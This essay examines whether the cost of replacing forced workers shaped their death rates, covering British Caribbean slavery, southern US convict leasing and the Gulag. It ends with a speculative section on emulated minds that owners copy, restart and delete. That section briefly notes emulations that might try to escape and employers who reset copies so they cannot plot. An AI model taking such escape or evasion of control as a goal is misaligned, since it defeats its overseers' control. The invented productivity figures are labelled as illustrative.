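The enslaved populations of the British colonies kept shrinking. In a comment on Higman's figures, the economist Gerald Friedman calculates that the enslaved population of the new sugar colonies, which Britain had acquired since 1763, fell by 19 percent between 1810 and 1830. The fall was about 3 percent in older sugar colonies such as Barbados and Antigua, and 8 percent in Jamaica. In the new colonies, the share of enslaved people working on sugar estates rose from 55 to 71 percent as planters gave up cotton and coffee. That shift could have raised the death rate even if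 sugar planters had begun to work people less hard.

Sheridan reprints the birth and death rates that Higman calculated from the registers for five colonies. The table gives the earliest and latest rates, per 1,000 people a year, and the compensation owners received for each worker when slavery ended.

| Colony | Compensation per worker | Births | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados, 1817–1832 | £25 | 31.7, then 40.7 | 28.3, then 30.6 |
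| Antigua, 1817–1827 | £18 | 18.5, then 25.5 | 22.8, then 25.2 |
| Jamaica, 1817–1832 | £23 | 23.6, then 23.2 | 24.3, then 28.0 |
| Trinidad, 1816–1828 | £56 | 19.3, then 18.0 | 37.6, then 25.5 |
| Demerara, 1817–1832 | £59 | 20.9, then 20.2 | 30.3, then 34.7 |

Only Trinidad's death rate fell. Small changes may mean little, because a single epidemic could change the rate a lot. In Grenada, the rate varied between 26.6 and 43.2 within fifteen years, and whooping cough killed 128 children aged ten or under in 1830. Still, the registers show no general decline in deaths during the years when owners had no new captives to buy.

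The colonies Britain settled in the seventeenth century, apart from Jamaica, mostly had the best records. Those it acquired in the late eighteenth century lost the most people, though their losses were generally shrinking. Losses in Jamaica and Dominica were small but growing.

### Where replacements cost the most

The government based compensation on what people had sold for in each colony between 1823 and 1830, so the figures can be used to compare prices with deaths. A worker in British Guiana was valued at about two and a half times as much as one in Jamaica. Yet Demerara's death rate was the highest of the five in the last returns, so a high price was not enough to protect people.

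Workers cost so much there because they produced so much. Drescher reports that in 1815–19 the four most productive British colonies made twice as much sugar per enslaved person as the four least productive, and by 1834 more than three times as much. Driving people hard could therefore still be profitable even though replacements were expensive, as on Louisiana's sugar plantations. However, differences in where people were born complicate the comparison. In about 1817, more than half of the enslaved people in Trinidad and British Guiana had come from Africa, against 7 percent in Barbados.

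It is not clear that replacements became more expensive in Jamaica. A captive had cost about £58 there in 1796–99, and the buyer had also risked losing that person in seasoning. Parliament later paid £20 million in compensation, a little under half the assessed value of the people it freed, which implies that a Jamaican worker sold for roughly £50 in the 1820s. After 1807, planters as a group could not replace everyone who died, but any one of them could still buy workers from a neighbour who was giving up. Sugar was cheaper by the 1820s, so £50 may have been more relative to the profit from extra work, but the price of a replacement had not risen steeply.

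### Why Barbados grew

In Barbados, births had risen to match deaths by about 1810. It was the only major sugar colony where the registers show natural increase throughout, at 3 per 1,000 a year in 1817–20 and at least 10 per 1,000 after 1823. Its overall death rate was slightly higher than Jamaica's, but its birth rate was about 40 per 1,000, compared with 23 in Jamaica, and this produced the growth.

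All those children also make the overall death rate misleading. If 46 percent of children with recorded births died before fifteen, as in the earlier estimate for Jamaica, then in 1829–32 Barbados had about 12 deaths at fifteen or older per 1,000 inhabitants, and Jamaica about 17. Adults in Barbados probably lived longer than adults in Jamaica, despite what the overall death rates suggest.

Barbados had about 86 males for every 100 females, but this explains little of the difference between its birth rate and Jamaica's. If Jamaica had had the same proportion of women, bearing children at the same rate, its birth rate would have risen by only one or two per 1,000. The rest of the difference must come from differences in age, health, work and family life, or in how many births owners recorded.

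Higman found that Barbadian planters put children to work unusually early. More than 40 percent were working in the fields by age nine and more than 70 percent by fourteen, compared with 5 and 25 percent in Trinidad. This helped planters maintain output while getting fairly little work time from the gangs of strong adults. Children also began to repay the cost of their food sooner, which would have made births more profitable in Barbados than in Trinidad if everything else had been equal.

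The price of children does not explain Barbados's high birth rate. Compensation for a child under six was only £3.90 there, compared with £7.70 in Jamaica and £22.20 in Trinidad. Higman also finds no evidence that Barbadians were raising children to sell to the new colonies. Drescher adds that the island's enslaved population grew by fewer than 2,500 between 1818 and 1825, so it could not have supplied the new colonies the way Virginia supplied the cotton states.

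Barbados had so few African-born people by 1817 that its planters must have come to rely mainly on local births before the trade closed. The 1807 Act may have strengthened their interest in births, but the earlier shift probably contributed more to the natural increase.

In 1788 the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson described twenty-six plantations on nine West Indian islands that had also maintained their enslaved populations without the slave trade. *‘Not that of mere accident, but of humane treatment’* (Smith 2018) studies a later example, the Grand Sable sugar estate in St Vincent, where births exceeded deaths in the nineteenth century. Defenders of slavery publicised the estate as proof of good treatment. These cases show that natural decrease was not inevitable on a sugar estate, but they do not show what was typical, because both sides chose examples that suited them.

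### Paying for births

Abolitionists disagreed about what owners would do once they could no longer buy captives. William Wilberforce expected prudent planters to make the survival and increase of their workforces their "grand, constant, and incessant concern." His ally James Stephen was less hopeful, because he thought natural increase would require much lighter work, especially for women, and more spending on food and infant care. He came to believe that planters would not give up present profits for this, and that Parliament would have to free the enslaved.

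Planters and colonial governments took measures to lower deaths and raise births, which historians call "amelioration". Some came well before 1807. Sheridan describes instructions that Philip Gibbes, an absentee owner in Barbados, claimed to have written before the American Revolution. Gibbes gave mothers half a day off each month for every child, up to four, and set aside hospital rooms for childbirth. A Jamaican law of 1792 gave overseers £3 for each birth that added to an estate's numbers, and excused women with six living children from hard labour. Captives were becoming more expensive in those years, but abolitionists were also attacking the planters in Parliament, so either pressure could explain the measures.

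Letters from Lord Penrhyn's Jamaican estates are more revealing about motives. In 1805 his attorney, Rowland Fearon, wrote that he moved women to light work as soon as he saw they were pregnant. He paid the midwife 6s 8d and the mother 3s 4d for each baby who reached one month. When Parliament abolished the trade, another of Penrhyn's men, Samuel Jeffries, wrote that planters must now be "satisfied with less produce". He recommended giving the heaviest jobs to men so that women could raise more children. This is good evidence that the closure changed one manager's calculations, but seven years later the estates were still losing a small number of people.

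Matthew Gregory Lewis, a novelist who had inherited two Jamaican estates, went further. On a visit in 1816 he promised the mother and the midwife a dollar each for every infant who survived fourteen days. He gave mothers a scarlet belt with a silver medal for each child, and built a new maternity hospital. Two years later he complained that only twelve or thirteen children a year were being born among more than 330 people. That is about 38 births per 1,000 people a year, well above the recorded Jamaican average of 23. The population had still fallen because several people had died, including some of his most valuable workers.

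These schemes also gave managers more control over women's private lives. Lewis kept a "breeding list". John Baillie, another Jamaican planter, offered mothers two dollars to wean a child within twelve months, since breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy. No mother accepted between 1808 and 1832. Baillie explained that nursing mothers received other indulgences, which they evidently valued more than the money.

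The need for field labour worked against the rewards. As the men bought from Africa died, planters replaced them in the gangs with women. On the York sugar estate in Jamaica, women made up 55 percent of field workers in 1778 and 63 percent in 1829. Forster and Smith found the same shift at Mesopotamia after the younger Barham stopped buying new arrivals from Africa. Although he also offered inducements, including a heifer for each deserving mother, the estate recorded 233 deaths and 124 births between 1799 and 1818. That is about 35 deaths per 1,000 people a year, higher than its average of 30 for 1762 to 1833. By the simple version of the replacement-cost argument, the rate should have fallen once Barham gave up his cheapest source of replacements.

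### Did amelioration do any good?

Sheridan concludes that planters continued to value women more as workers than as mothers, and that amelioration had little or no success. Ward (2018), in *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery*, is more positive, based on the recorded heights of runaways and former slaves held in Jamaican workhouses between 1788 and 1838. Adults born in Jamaica grew taller over the period, and their height advantage over those born in Africa widened. Townspeople were overrepresented among the detainees, but Ward checked the trend against estate records and heights from the eastern Caribbean. He attributes the increase in height to deliberate policy by slaveholders.

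Height mainly reflects food, illness and work in childhood. Someone who was thirty in 1825 grew up while slave ships were still arriving. Some of the improvement Ward found must therefore have begun before 1807, so the closure cannot have caused that part.

The registers offer better evidence for the years after the closure. Ward finds that infants and young children in Jamaica survived at considerably higher rates by 1832 than in 1817. These children would not be productive for years, so he argues that owners were investing in the future and did not expect slavery to end soon. His finding need not contradict Sheridan, because more children could have survived even though the birth rate stayed low. It also fits the replacement-cost argument better than the adult death rates do, since owners who could no longer buy people from slave ships had more reason to keep babies alive.

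### An older population with fewer newcomers

Some changes would have followed the closure whatever owners did, most importantly the end of seasoning. Cuba provides a comparison because planters there kept buying Africans after the British had stopped. Its enslaved population rose from 199,000 in 1817 to 310,000 in 1830, an increase of 111,000. If arrivals matched Drescher's average of 12,300 a year, Cuba received about 160,000 people over that period. The shortfall would then be about 15 per 1,000 a year, while Jamaica was losing about 4 per 1,000.

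Deaths during seasoning could explain nearly all of that difference. If between a quarter and a third of newcomers died, seasoning alone would have killed 12 to 16 people per 1,000 in Cuba each year. The Cuban shortfall also includes people who gained their freedom, and arrivals may not have matched the average. So the comparison is not clear evidence that British planters had become gentler than Cuban ones with seasoned workers.

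Ageing, however, raised the death rate. Before 1807, planters had kept their workforces young by buying people in their teens and twenties. After the trade closed, the last people they had bought grew old. In Demerara and neighbouring Essequibo, Higman found that the average age rose from 25 to 30 between 1817 and 1832, and the proportion over fifty from 4.3 to 14.1 percent. If people over fifty died at an invented rate of 70 per 1,000 a year and everyone else at an invented rate of 25, the larger share of old people would add about 4 deaths per 1,000. Demerara's recorded death rate rose by as much between its first and last returns.

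The same process hides what was happening to younger people in Jamaica. Ward separates creoles from Africans in the registers and finds that creoles were replacing themselves by the late 1820s, even though deaths exceeded births in the enslaved population as a whole. This was not true everywhere, since Higman had found plantations and parishes where the creole population failed to grow. Jamaica's turn to natural increase came only around 1840, when someone who had arrived at twenty on one of the last slave ships would have been in their fifties. With creoles already replacing themselves, the island's population might well have begun to grow as that older generation died out, even if slavery had continued.

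### How much can dearer replacement explain?

Jamaica's yearly loss fell from about 20 per 1,000 in the last quarter of the eighteenth century to about 4 in 1810–30. In the earlier estimate, the whole improvement came from fewer deaths after age fifteen, which fell from 32 to 16 per 1,000 inhabitants. The end of seasoning accounts for about 12 of that 16-point drop.

The change in the sex ratio explains a little more. Males made up 56 percent of Jamaica's enslaved population in 1790 and 50 percent in 1817. If men died at twice the rate of women, roughly as Tulloch found, the change would have lowered the death rate by about 1 per 1,000. Ageing would have raised it, perhaps by 2 per 1,000 if Jamaica's enslaved population aged half as much as Demerara's.

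| Cause | Change in yearly deaths after fifteen, per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| End of seasoning | −12 |
| Smaller proportion of men | −1 |
| Older population | +2 |
| Better survival for other reasons | −5 |
| Total | −16 |

The figure of 5 is what remains after subtracting the other estimates, so any error in them changes it. If seasoning killed a quarter of newcomers rather than a third, the figure rises to about 8, and if Jamaica's population aged as much as Demerara's, it rises to about 7. If the birth rate before 1800 was 18 per 1,000 rather than 23, there were fewer deaths in that period and the figure drops to 2 or 3.

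Survival also improved for reasons other than the cost of a replacement. Planters were trying to answer their critics in Britain, and some had begun to vaccinate people against smallpox. On the Tudway estates in Antigua, vaccination replaced inoculation, which was older and riskier, between 1804 and 1809. Vaccination was cheap enough that an owner might have paid for it even while captives were easy to buy.

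Closing the trade therefore reduced deaths in Jamaica, but mostly because captives who would have died during seasoning no longer arrived. The higher cost of replacing workers probably explains less than a third of the fall in adult deaths, and may explain almost none of it, since workers in Jamaica were hardly more expensive in the 1820s than captives had been in the 1790s. The case for an effect on children is somewhat stronger, because their survival improved in the years when owners could not buy captives from slave ships.

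## What happened when forced workers cost their users nothing to replace?

Jamaican planters paid something for each captive, even when captives were cheapest. The cases closest to free replacement involve forced workers whom their users never bought. In one case, which began just after the Civil War, southern US states rented prisoners to private employers. The states used an exception for people convicted of crimes in the constitutional amendment that abolished slavery in 1865.

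### Renting prisoners

Mancini (1996), in *One Dies, Get Another*, traces this practice, known as convict leasing, from 1866 to 1928. According to Brinkley's (1999) review of the book, every former Confederate state except Virginia adopted it. The Civil War had wrecked most southern prisons, and the states had little money to rebuild them. Adamson (1983), in *Punishment after Slavery*, argues that leasing was also a substitute for slavery, providing cheap labour and a way to restore white supremacy. In 1878, Black people made up 1,122 of Georgia's 1,239 convicts.

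The employer, or lessee, took the prisoners to a mine, railroad, turpentine camp or plantation, and fed, housed, guarded and punished them there. Northern states also sold prisoners' labour, but they generally kept them in prison under state wardens. Southern officials often lost track of their prisoners. In 1874 the president of Louisiana's penitentiary board said that the convicts might be "at the bottom of the Mississippi for all I know". When the novelist George Washington Cable asked for a report on the Arkansas penitentiary, the lessee wrote back that the prison's business was his private business (Cable 1885, *The Convict Lease System in the Southern States*).

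At first, many of those who leased convicts paid nothing. Georgia and North Carolina gave convicts to railroad contractors, and Arkansas and Mississippi paid contractors to take theirs. In 1874 Joseph E. Brown, Georgia's wartime governor, got the first hundred convicts for his coal mines at $11 each. Later a single company leased all of Tennessee's prisoners for $101,000 a year. The state held 1,336 people at the end of 1882, so the rent came to about $76 per prisoner.

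These payments were rent, and a lessee owed the state nothing if a prisoner died. In the work-rate rule, rent works like upkeep. It affects whether an employer wants convicts at all, but gives him no reason to keep one alive.

A mining or tunnelling contractor who hired enslaved workers had to compensate the owner if one died in a cave-in or explosion. Adamson finds that contractors therefore took some care over safety, and that nobody had the same incentive to protect convicts. A machinist in North Carolina said that a convict worked in the worst places because "if he dies it is a small loss". South Carolina's prison warden admitted in 1880 that far fewer convicts would have died or been hurt if they had been "property having a value to preserve". Mancini takes his title from a southerner who told a national charities conference in 1883 that an owner could afford to look after a good slave,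 but nobody owned the convicts, so when one died the lessee got another.

A state could have charged lessees for prisoners' deaths. South Carolina fined them for every prisoner who escaped, and by 1881 lessees owed the state about $25,000.

New convicts were also easy to find. In the mid-1870s Mississippi made the theft of a pig or anything else worth more than $10 punishable by up to five years of hard labour. The number of state convicts rose from 272 in 1874 to 1,072 at the end of 1877. In some places company agents travelled from one county court to the next, collecting people as judges sentenced them.

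### How many leased prisoners died

P. D. Sims, a physician and prison reformer from Tennessee, compared the reports of thirty-nine state prisons over several years and presented the results to the National Prison Congress in 1886. The eleven prisons that leased out their convicts had a death rate of 64 per 1,000 a year, compared with 15 per 1,000 in the other twenty-eight.

The table compares his averages with rates for particular groups of convicts. The North Carolina rate comes from Cable, who worked from official reports, and the rates for the Milner mine and the Greenwood and Augusta Railroad come from Adamson. The other two are based on counts of prisoners and deaths in the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System*.

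| Prisoners | Period | Deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 28 prisons without leasing | several years before 1886 | 15 |
| 11 prisons with leasing | several years before 1886 | 64 |
| North Carolina, railroad convicts | 1879–80 | 115 |
| Alabama, state convicts in mines | two years to 1896 | 68 |
| Alabama, county convicts in mines | two years to 1896 | 121 |
| Milner coal mine, Alabama | 1883 | 360 |
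| Greenwood and Augusta Railroad camps | worst year | 530 |

The Encyclopedia of Alabama puts the death rate of state prisoners at 4 to 5 percent a year. But it also reports that 233 of them died in two years when the mines held about 1,710, which is nearly 7 percent a year.

An Alabama physician estimated in 1883 that most convicts died within three years. About a quarter would have survived that long at the Milner mine's death rate, compared with about four fifths at the rate for state convicts in the 1890s. The estimate therefore fits the worst camps but probably not the whole system.

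Sims's comparison does not isolate the effect of leasing. Most prisons without leasing were outside the South and kept their inmates indoors, away from mines and malarial swamps. Many of the southern prisoners were also recently freed people who may have been in poor health when they were arrested.

Other features of the records make leasing look safer than it was. North Carolina and Tennessee leased out only able-bodied prisoners and took back those whose health the work had ruined. Of the 178 North Carolina railroad convicts who died in 1879–80, 21 died after returning to the penitentiary. Alabama's coal companies often sent sick or dying prisoners home, so some of those deaths probably were never counted. Even in the uncorrected records, leased convicts died at about three times the rate of enslaved southerners before the war, about 2 percent of whom died each year by Tadman's figures.

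An enslaved worker had cost roughly $1,000 before the war. If lessees had been charged that much for each prisoner who died, then at 64 deaths per 1,000 prisoners a year, they would have paid an average of $64 more per prisoner each year, nearly doubling the rent in Tennessee.

The states sometimes gained surprisingly little. North Carolina's warden reported that over the two years in which those 178 people died, the convicts earned $678.78 more than the prison department cost.

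### Did a quarter of Alabama's leased convicts die in 1873?

Many accounts of leasing repeat that 25 percent of all Black leased convicts died in 1873, usually referring to Alabama. Brinkley's review gives the figure in a paragraph about Alabama, but the sentence does not name the state or cite a source. Digital History's *Convict Lease System* (2019) repeats it in almost the same words, so it adds no independent support.

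A rate that high is possible. Alabama's convicts worked on railroads at the time and, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, died at extremely high rates. The railroad companies paid the state nothing for them. But a 25 percent death rate across the South would be about four times Sims's average for leased prisons. Without the official returns for 1873, it is safer to treat the figure as a possible rate for Alabama in a bad year than as an established one.

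Brinkley and Ehsan, in *Convict Leasing in the South*, both claim that leased convicts died at ten times the rate of prisoners in other states. Sims's figures imply a ratio of a little over four. The higher ratio fits some camps, such as those on the North Carolina railroads, but not leasing as a whole.

### Why leasing ended

Mancini concludes that leasing ended mainly because of rising lease prices and years of economic decline, and that moral opposition did little. The timing supports this. Brinkley notes that newspapers and journals in every state reported the abuses within two years of the start of leasing, and again at almost every election. Yet leasing lasted until 1908 in Georgia and 1928 in Alabama.

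Rents rose a lot in that time. In 1888 the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company agreed to lease all of Alabama's able-bodied convicts for between $9 and $18.50 a month each, depending on ability. In Georgia, bids eventually reached the wages of free workers, so leasing no longer saved employers money. Ehsan adds that convicts made themselves less profitable by working slowly, pretending to be ill and loading coal cars with slate.

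Free workers also fought convict leasing, because employers used convicts to break strikes and hold down pay. Where Tennessee mines brought in convicts, the rate for free miners fell from $1.25 to $0.50 a ton. Violent conflict followed, and the state ended leasing in 1896.

Protest played a somewhat larger part in ending convict leasing in Alabama. In 1924 a prisoner died after being lowered into a vat of boiling water, and the investigation led to new attempts to abolish the system. But the Tennessee company had already announced in 1912 that it would use only free miners. The state then ran the prison mines itself and took in more than $1 million that year. Officials had decades of evidence about the deaths but kept taking the income until the system ended.

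High rents gave employers a reason to hire other workers instead of convicts, but they did not give lessees a reason to take better care of the convicts they had, since a convict's death still cost them nothing.

### The Soviet camps

Anderson and Tollison use the same reasoning to explain deaths in the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps. A camp manager did not own the prisoners and could not sell them. His superiors judged him by whether he met a quota, such as a set number of tons of gold or miles of road. If prisoners died, the secret police could replace them by arresting more people, but machinery and medical care used resources that he could have spent on other things, including his own comfort. He therefore had reason to work prisoners to death even if he bore them no malice. Anderson and Tollison allow that he would have spent a little on keeping prisoners alive if newcomers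 needed training.

The historian Robert Conquest thought instead that the planners of Kolyma, a group of camps in the far north-east, deliberately set out to produce both gold and death, and that the threat of the camps helped the government control everyone else. On this view, the prisoners would have suffered even if they had been expensive to replace.

Anderson and Tollison object that a government that only wanted people dead would have killed them near their homes instead of shipping them across Siberia, where labour was scarce. The Soviet government shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, so it did not need camps to kill people. But the objection does not answer the point about fear. People fear a camp more if they expect to die there, and a government might accept losing some labour to create that fear.

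Anderson and Tollison's article appeared in 1985, before historians could use the Soviet archives, and it repeats an estimate that 40 million prisoners died before 1950. The archives record about 1.6 million deaths in the camps and labour colonies between 1930 and 1953. That count is too low, because camps released many prisoners who were about to die, but the missing deaths are far too few to explain the gap. The prisoner population peaked at about 2.5 million, well below the 7 to 12 million that the article cites for the 1930s and 1940s.

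The yearly death rates, which the historian Viktor Zemskov published from these records, fit their argument less well than the total does. About 3 percent of camp prisoners died in 1940, about 25 percent in 1942, and less than 1 percent a year in the early 1950s. Managers did not buy prisoners in any of those years. Hunger during the German invasion explains the peak much better than a change in replacement cost does. Free replacement may have left managers with little reason to protect prisoners when food ran short, but it did not produce mass death every year.

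Anderson and Tollison also exaggerate the contrast with American slavery. Following Fogel and Engerman, they claim that enslaved people's life expectancy at birth was similar to that of whites. Steckel's later estimates rule this out, because far more enslaved children than white children died before fifteen. Even if everyone who reached fifteen, enslaved or white, had lived another forty years, life expectancy at birth would have been about nine years shorter for enslaved people than for whites.

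### Irishmen for the dangerous jobs

If owners protected workers because a death cost money, they should have given the most dangerous jobs to people they did not own. Frederick Law Olmsted, a northern journalist who toured the South in the 1850s, reported such cases. A Virginia planter told him that he had hired Irishmen to drain land because the work was dangerous and a slave's death would be a considerable loss. On an Alabama river, Olmsted watched enslaved men push heavy cotton bales down a steep bank to a steamboat, where Irishmen caught them at the bottom. The mate said that the enslaved men were worth too much to risk, while nobody lost anything if an Irishman went overboard or broke his back.

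These are anecdotes from a critic of slavery, and they do not show how common the practice was. A planter might also have hired a gang for a drainage job because his own workers were busy with the crop. But both men stated their reason, and it matches what the manager of Parham in Antigua wrote when he hired a jobbing gang to dig cane holes.

The Irish labourers were free, so unlike the convicts, they could turn down a job they knew was dangerous or ask for more pay, at least if they had other work to go to. Their employers might then have had to pay for the danger through wages, even though a labourer's death cost them nothing.

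### How much of this was the price?

The change from hired slaves to leased convicts is the closest thing to a test of how replacement cost affected mortality. Employers in the same region used both for mining and railroad work, but only the slaves' owners could claim compensation for a death. Adamson gives no death rates for hired slaves in those jobs, so the comparison relies on wardens' and workers' explanations of the difference between the two groups.

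Race mattered as well as price. Free replacement let lessees ignore deaths, but state officials chose which prisoners to send them. A white convict cost a lessee no more to replace than a Black one, yet officials in most states kept white convicts inside the penitentiary. In Mississippi, no white convict left it to work on the plantations and railroads. Texas leased out prisoners of all races but sent Black convicts to the sugar plantations and the others to less dangerous work. Officials said white prisoners were more likely to escape. Adamson thinks they were preserving the racial order, and that the brutality in the camps went far beyond what was needed to make people work.

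Lessees also controlled convicts for only a few years, so they lost at most the rest of a sentence when one died, whereas someone who owned a worker for life lost decades of labour if that person died young. The rest of a sentence could still be valuable. Alabama coal companies often faked reports of bad conduct to keep experienced miners in prison longer, so they evidently did not think a new convict was as good as a trained one. And a company that already had the right to every able-bodied convict in the state could not ask for an extra one when someone died. Unless the courts convicted more people, it had one worker fewer until the dead convict's sentence would have ended.

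Daily quotas encouraged overwork. Convicts at the Dade Coal Company in Georgia lay in mud and water to dig enough coal to avoid a whipping. Soviet managers also had to meet production quotas. In both systems, missing today's target had immediate consequences, while a prisoner's death next year would have mattered little to the person in charge. Either higher replacement costs or a lower quota would have changed that calculation.

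In Alabama's mines, state and county convicts died at very different rates, and replacement cost cannot explain any of the gap because neither group cost the companies anything to replace. From 1885, inspectors regularly visited the state convicts, reduced their workloads and punishments, and made sure they knew their release dates. County convicts, who had mostly committed minor offences, had much less protection. In the two years to 1896, they died at nearly twice the rate of the state convicts. Inspection may not explain the whole gap, because county convicts also served shorter sentences, which gave the companies less reason to train them or keep them healthy.

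## What would an owner lose when a copied mind is worn out or deleted?

When a leased convict died in an Alabama mine, the coal company could replace him free of charge, but it lost his experience. An emulation is a person's brain run as software. Its owner could avoid most of that loss by starting every copy from a state saved after training.

### The parts of the cost

An owner who ends one copy and starts another on the same computer pays almost nothing for the stored copy itself. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes an economy in which emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. He expects that ems could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes, as they experience time.

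Running a copy costs much more than storing it. Hanson estimates that ems would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. But the owner pays these running costs whichever copy is running, as a planter paid for food whichever worker ate it, so they give the owner no reason to keep a particular copy.

A company that had paid to scan and train someone could also charge other people a licence fee for using copies, and users might have to pay it again each time they started one.

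Finally, the owner would lose whatever the old copy had learned since it was saved, plus the time it takes to brief the new one.

Training adds little to the cost of replacing a copied mind because the owner pays for it only once, whereas a Virginia planter had to pay for each child's upbringing. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of running the hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training a lawyer cost $1 million and the owner made a billion copies, each copy's share would be a tenth of a cent.

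The owner would also not need to protect a copy's health. Work does not damage a program's files, so a "worn-out" copy would be one whose mental state had worsened through tiredness, boredom or distress. An emulation accurate enough to think like a person would presumably tire like one too. But the owner could restore a state saved before the work began, and so would not have to feed invalids later or pay for seasoning.

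Even very slow wear would not matter much to an owner. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries, but an owner could then go back to a save from earlier in the same em's career.

### Copies that last a few hours

In Hanson's scenario, most ems are temporary copies, called "spurs", that end after a short task. An em makes a spur at the start of a working day, and by the end of the day the spur has either retired or ended. Many spur tasks take about a subjective hour. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says most ems last "only a few hours". Most would remember fifty years of life or more, so they would not be new minds in any ordinary sense.

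Hanson's main argument for spurs, copies that end after a short task, is that they don't need rest. An em that works eight hours and rests for sixteen uses three hours of computer time for every hour of work, while a spur that works eight hours and then ends uses one. If ems worked twelve hours a day, which he thinks more likely, using spurs would halve the computer time instead of cutting it by two thirds. When a spur ends, the owner loses whatever it learned from the task.

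A spur could also retire to a life of leisure at a slower speed. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so running a retiree at a thousandth of its working speed for a day would cost as much as running a working copy for about a minute and a half. This is cheap partly because the retiree would experience only a minute and a half of that day. An owner could afford it, but would have no financial reason to pay for it unless copies worked better when they expected to retire.

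The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar account in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to that part of the book, summarises his point that it will often be convenient to make a copy and later turn it off, "in a sense killing a person". Bostrom suggests that erasing a tired emulation at the end of the day and loading a rested one might be cheaper than letting it sleep. The new copy would remember nothing of the day, which would make the method useless for someone writing a book, but a trained shop assistant might need to remember a customer for only twenty minutes.

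Bostrom gives other reasons for ending copies. Demand for their work might fall, a better-trained version might become available, or an employer might reset workers regularly so that they had no time to plot. When demand falls, the owner can delete copies without paying to restart any. A planter in the same position had to feed idle workers or find a buyer for them.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that an owner could save an emulation regularly, find the moment when it was working best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for every short task. He thinks this could multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour, "at the cost of the deletion of enormous numbers of short-lived emulations". The evidence for this gain comes from studies of people, whose performance varies a lot with fatigue, distraction and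 boredom.

### Which parts are argued and which assumed

Hanson assumes that people will be able to emulate brains cheaply but won't understand them well enough to make more than a few tweaks. If he is right, an owner could copy and restore a worker, because an emulation is software. The saving from skipping rest is easy to calculate, but only if emulations need about as much rest as people and the job fits into one shift.

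Whether owners would use copies this way depends on markets and law. Hanson mostly assumes strong competition and little regulation. He told io9 that he does so because such scenarios are easier to analyse, though he also argues that places with costly rules would lose business to places without them. Bostrom makes the same assumptions for this part of his book and credits Hanson with the pioneering work. Shulman also cites Hanson. The three forecasts therefore share one line of reasoning and are not independent, and none draws on measured prices or observations of tired emulations.

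They also need copies that accept being ended. Shulman says that emulations who cared mainly about themselves would rather escape, and guarding against that would add to an owner's costs. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson expects competition to favour ems who regard an ending as little worse than forgetting a party because they had drunk too much. Some people already hold similar views. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which a little over a third of philosophers thought a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person would die. But the survey did not cover the situation a spur would face, in which one copy ends and another starts from an older save.

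Bostrom thinks it makes little difference whether copied minds work as slaves or as free workers. If competition pushes wages down to the cost of the computer, both get only the necessities. Hanson replied in the reading group's comments that having a low wage "is just not like being a slave", and that poor emulated minds could still live without pain or hunger. Bostrom is largely right on the narrower question of replacement, because anyone who pays for the computer saves money by ending a tired copy, although a free copy, unlike a slave, could refuse.

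Hanson assumed that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities. He told io9 that, at the rate he saw, AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in most areas. It has advanced far faster than that. By the time anyone can emulate a person, there may be little work for which an emulation is the best choice. That would undermine Hanson's picture of a whole economy of ems, but the reasoning about replacement cost would still apply to any emulation that somebody has a use for.

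### How long would an owner run a copy?

In the plantation version of the rule, the owner chose how hard to work people and their deaths followed from that. The owner of an emulation can also choose when each copy ends. If a copy produces Q(n) units of output in n hours, and replacing it costs the equivalent of R units, the average output per hour is:

(Q(n) − R) ÷ n

The computer costs the same every hour, so its cost does not affect the best run length. The owner should keep a copy running as long as its next hour will produce more than its hourly average so far.

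In an invented example, a copy working at a steady pace makes 100 units an hour for eight hours, then tires and makes 5 fewer in each hour after that. If the owner drives it harder, it makes 110 units an hour for four hours, then 20 fewer in each later hour.

| | Restart cost of 40 | Restart cost of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady pace, best run | 8 or 9 hours | 15 hours |
| Steady pace, average per hour | 95 | 64 |
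| Driven, best run | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| Driven, average per hour | 100 | about 36 |

With a restart cost of 40 units, the owner does best by driving each copy for four hours and replacing it before it slows down badly in the fifth. With a restart cost of 400, the owner has to keep each copy long enough to spread that expense, and a driven copy tires too soon for that. The two paces are equally profitable when a restart costs 76 units, about three quarters of an hour's output at the steady pace, and driving is more profitable below that.

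Cheap restarts can therefore make it profitable to drive copies harder, just as cheap captives could make it profitable to drive enslaved workers harder. But they also eliminate the hours when copies would be most tired. In the four-hour runs, no copy works past the point where it begins to tire, while at a restart cost of 400, each copy works seven hours past it. A higher replacement cost would give these copies longer lives and a gentler pace, but also more exhaustion.

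UVA Darden's *Give It a Rest, Part 2* describes Baucells and Zhao's model of human fatigue. In the model, the best plan for a short schedule is to work at maximum intensity with one break in the middle, while a long schedule requires more breaks. An owner who could restart copies at little expense could split a long schedule into a series of short ones, each worked by a fresh copy.

The owner could also let a tired copy sleep. If eight hours of sleep restored it completely, the best schedule at the steady pace would be sixteen hours of work and eight of sleep, which averages 59 units an hour over the whole day. Replacing the copy is more profitable even when a restart costs 400 units, and sleep becomes better only above about 473 units, or nearly five hours' output at the steady pace.

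These results depend on the invented figures, especially the 10 extra units an hour that driving adds at first. In work that requires care, driving might add nothing even in the first hour. Cheap restarts would then lead the owner to shorten the runs but not to set a harder pace.

### Experience that is hard to replace

An owner loses more by ending a copy that has learned something valuable since it was last saved. For many jobs, the owner could avoid this loss. Shulman points out that if a job requires a long briefing, the owner can take a new snapshot after the briefing and start all later copies from it.

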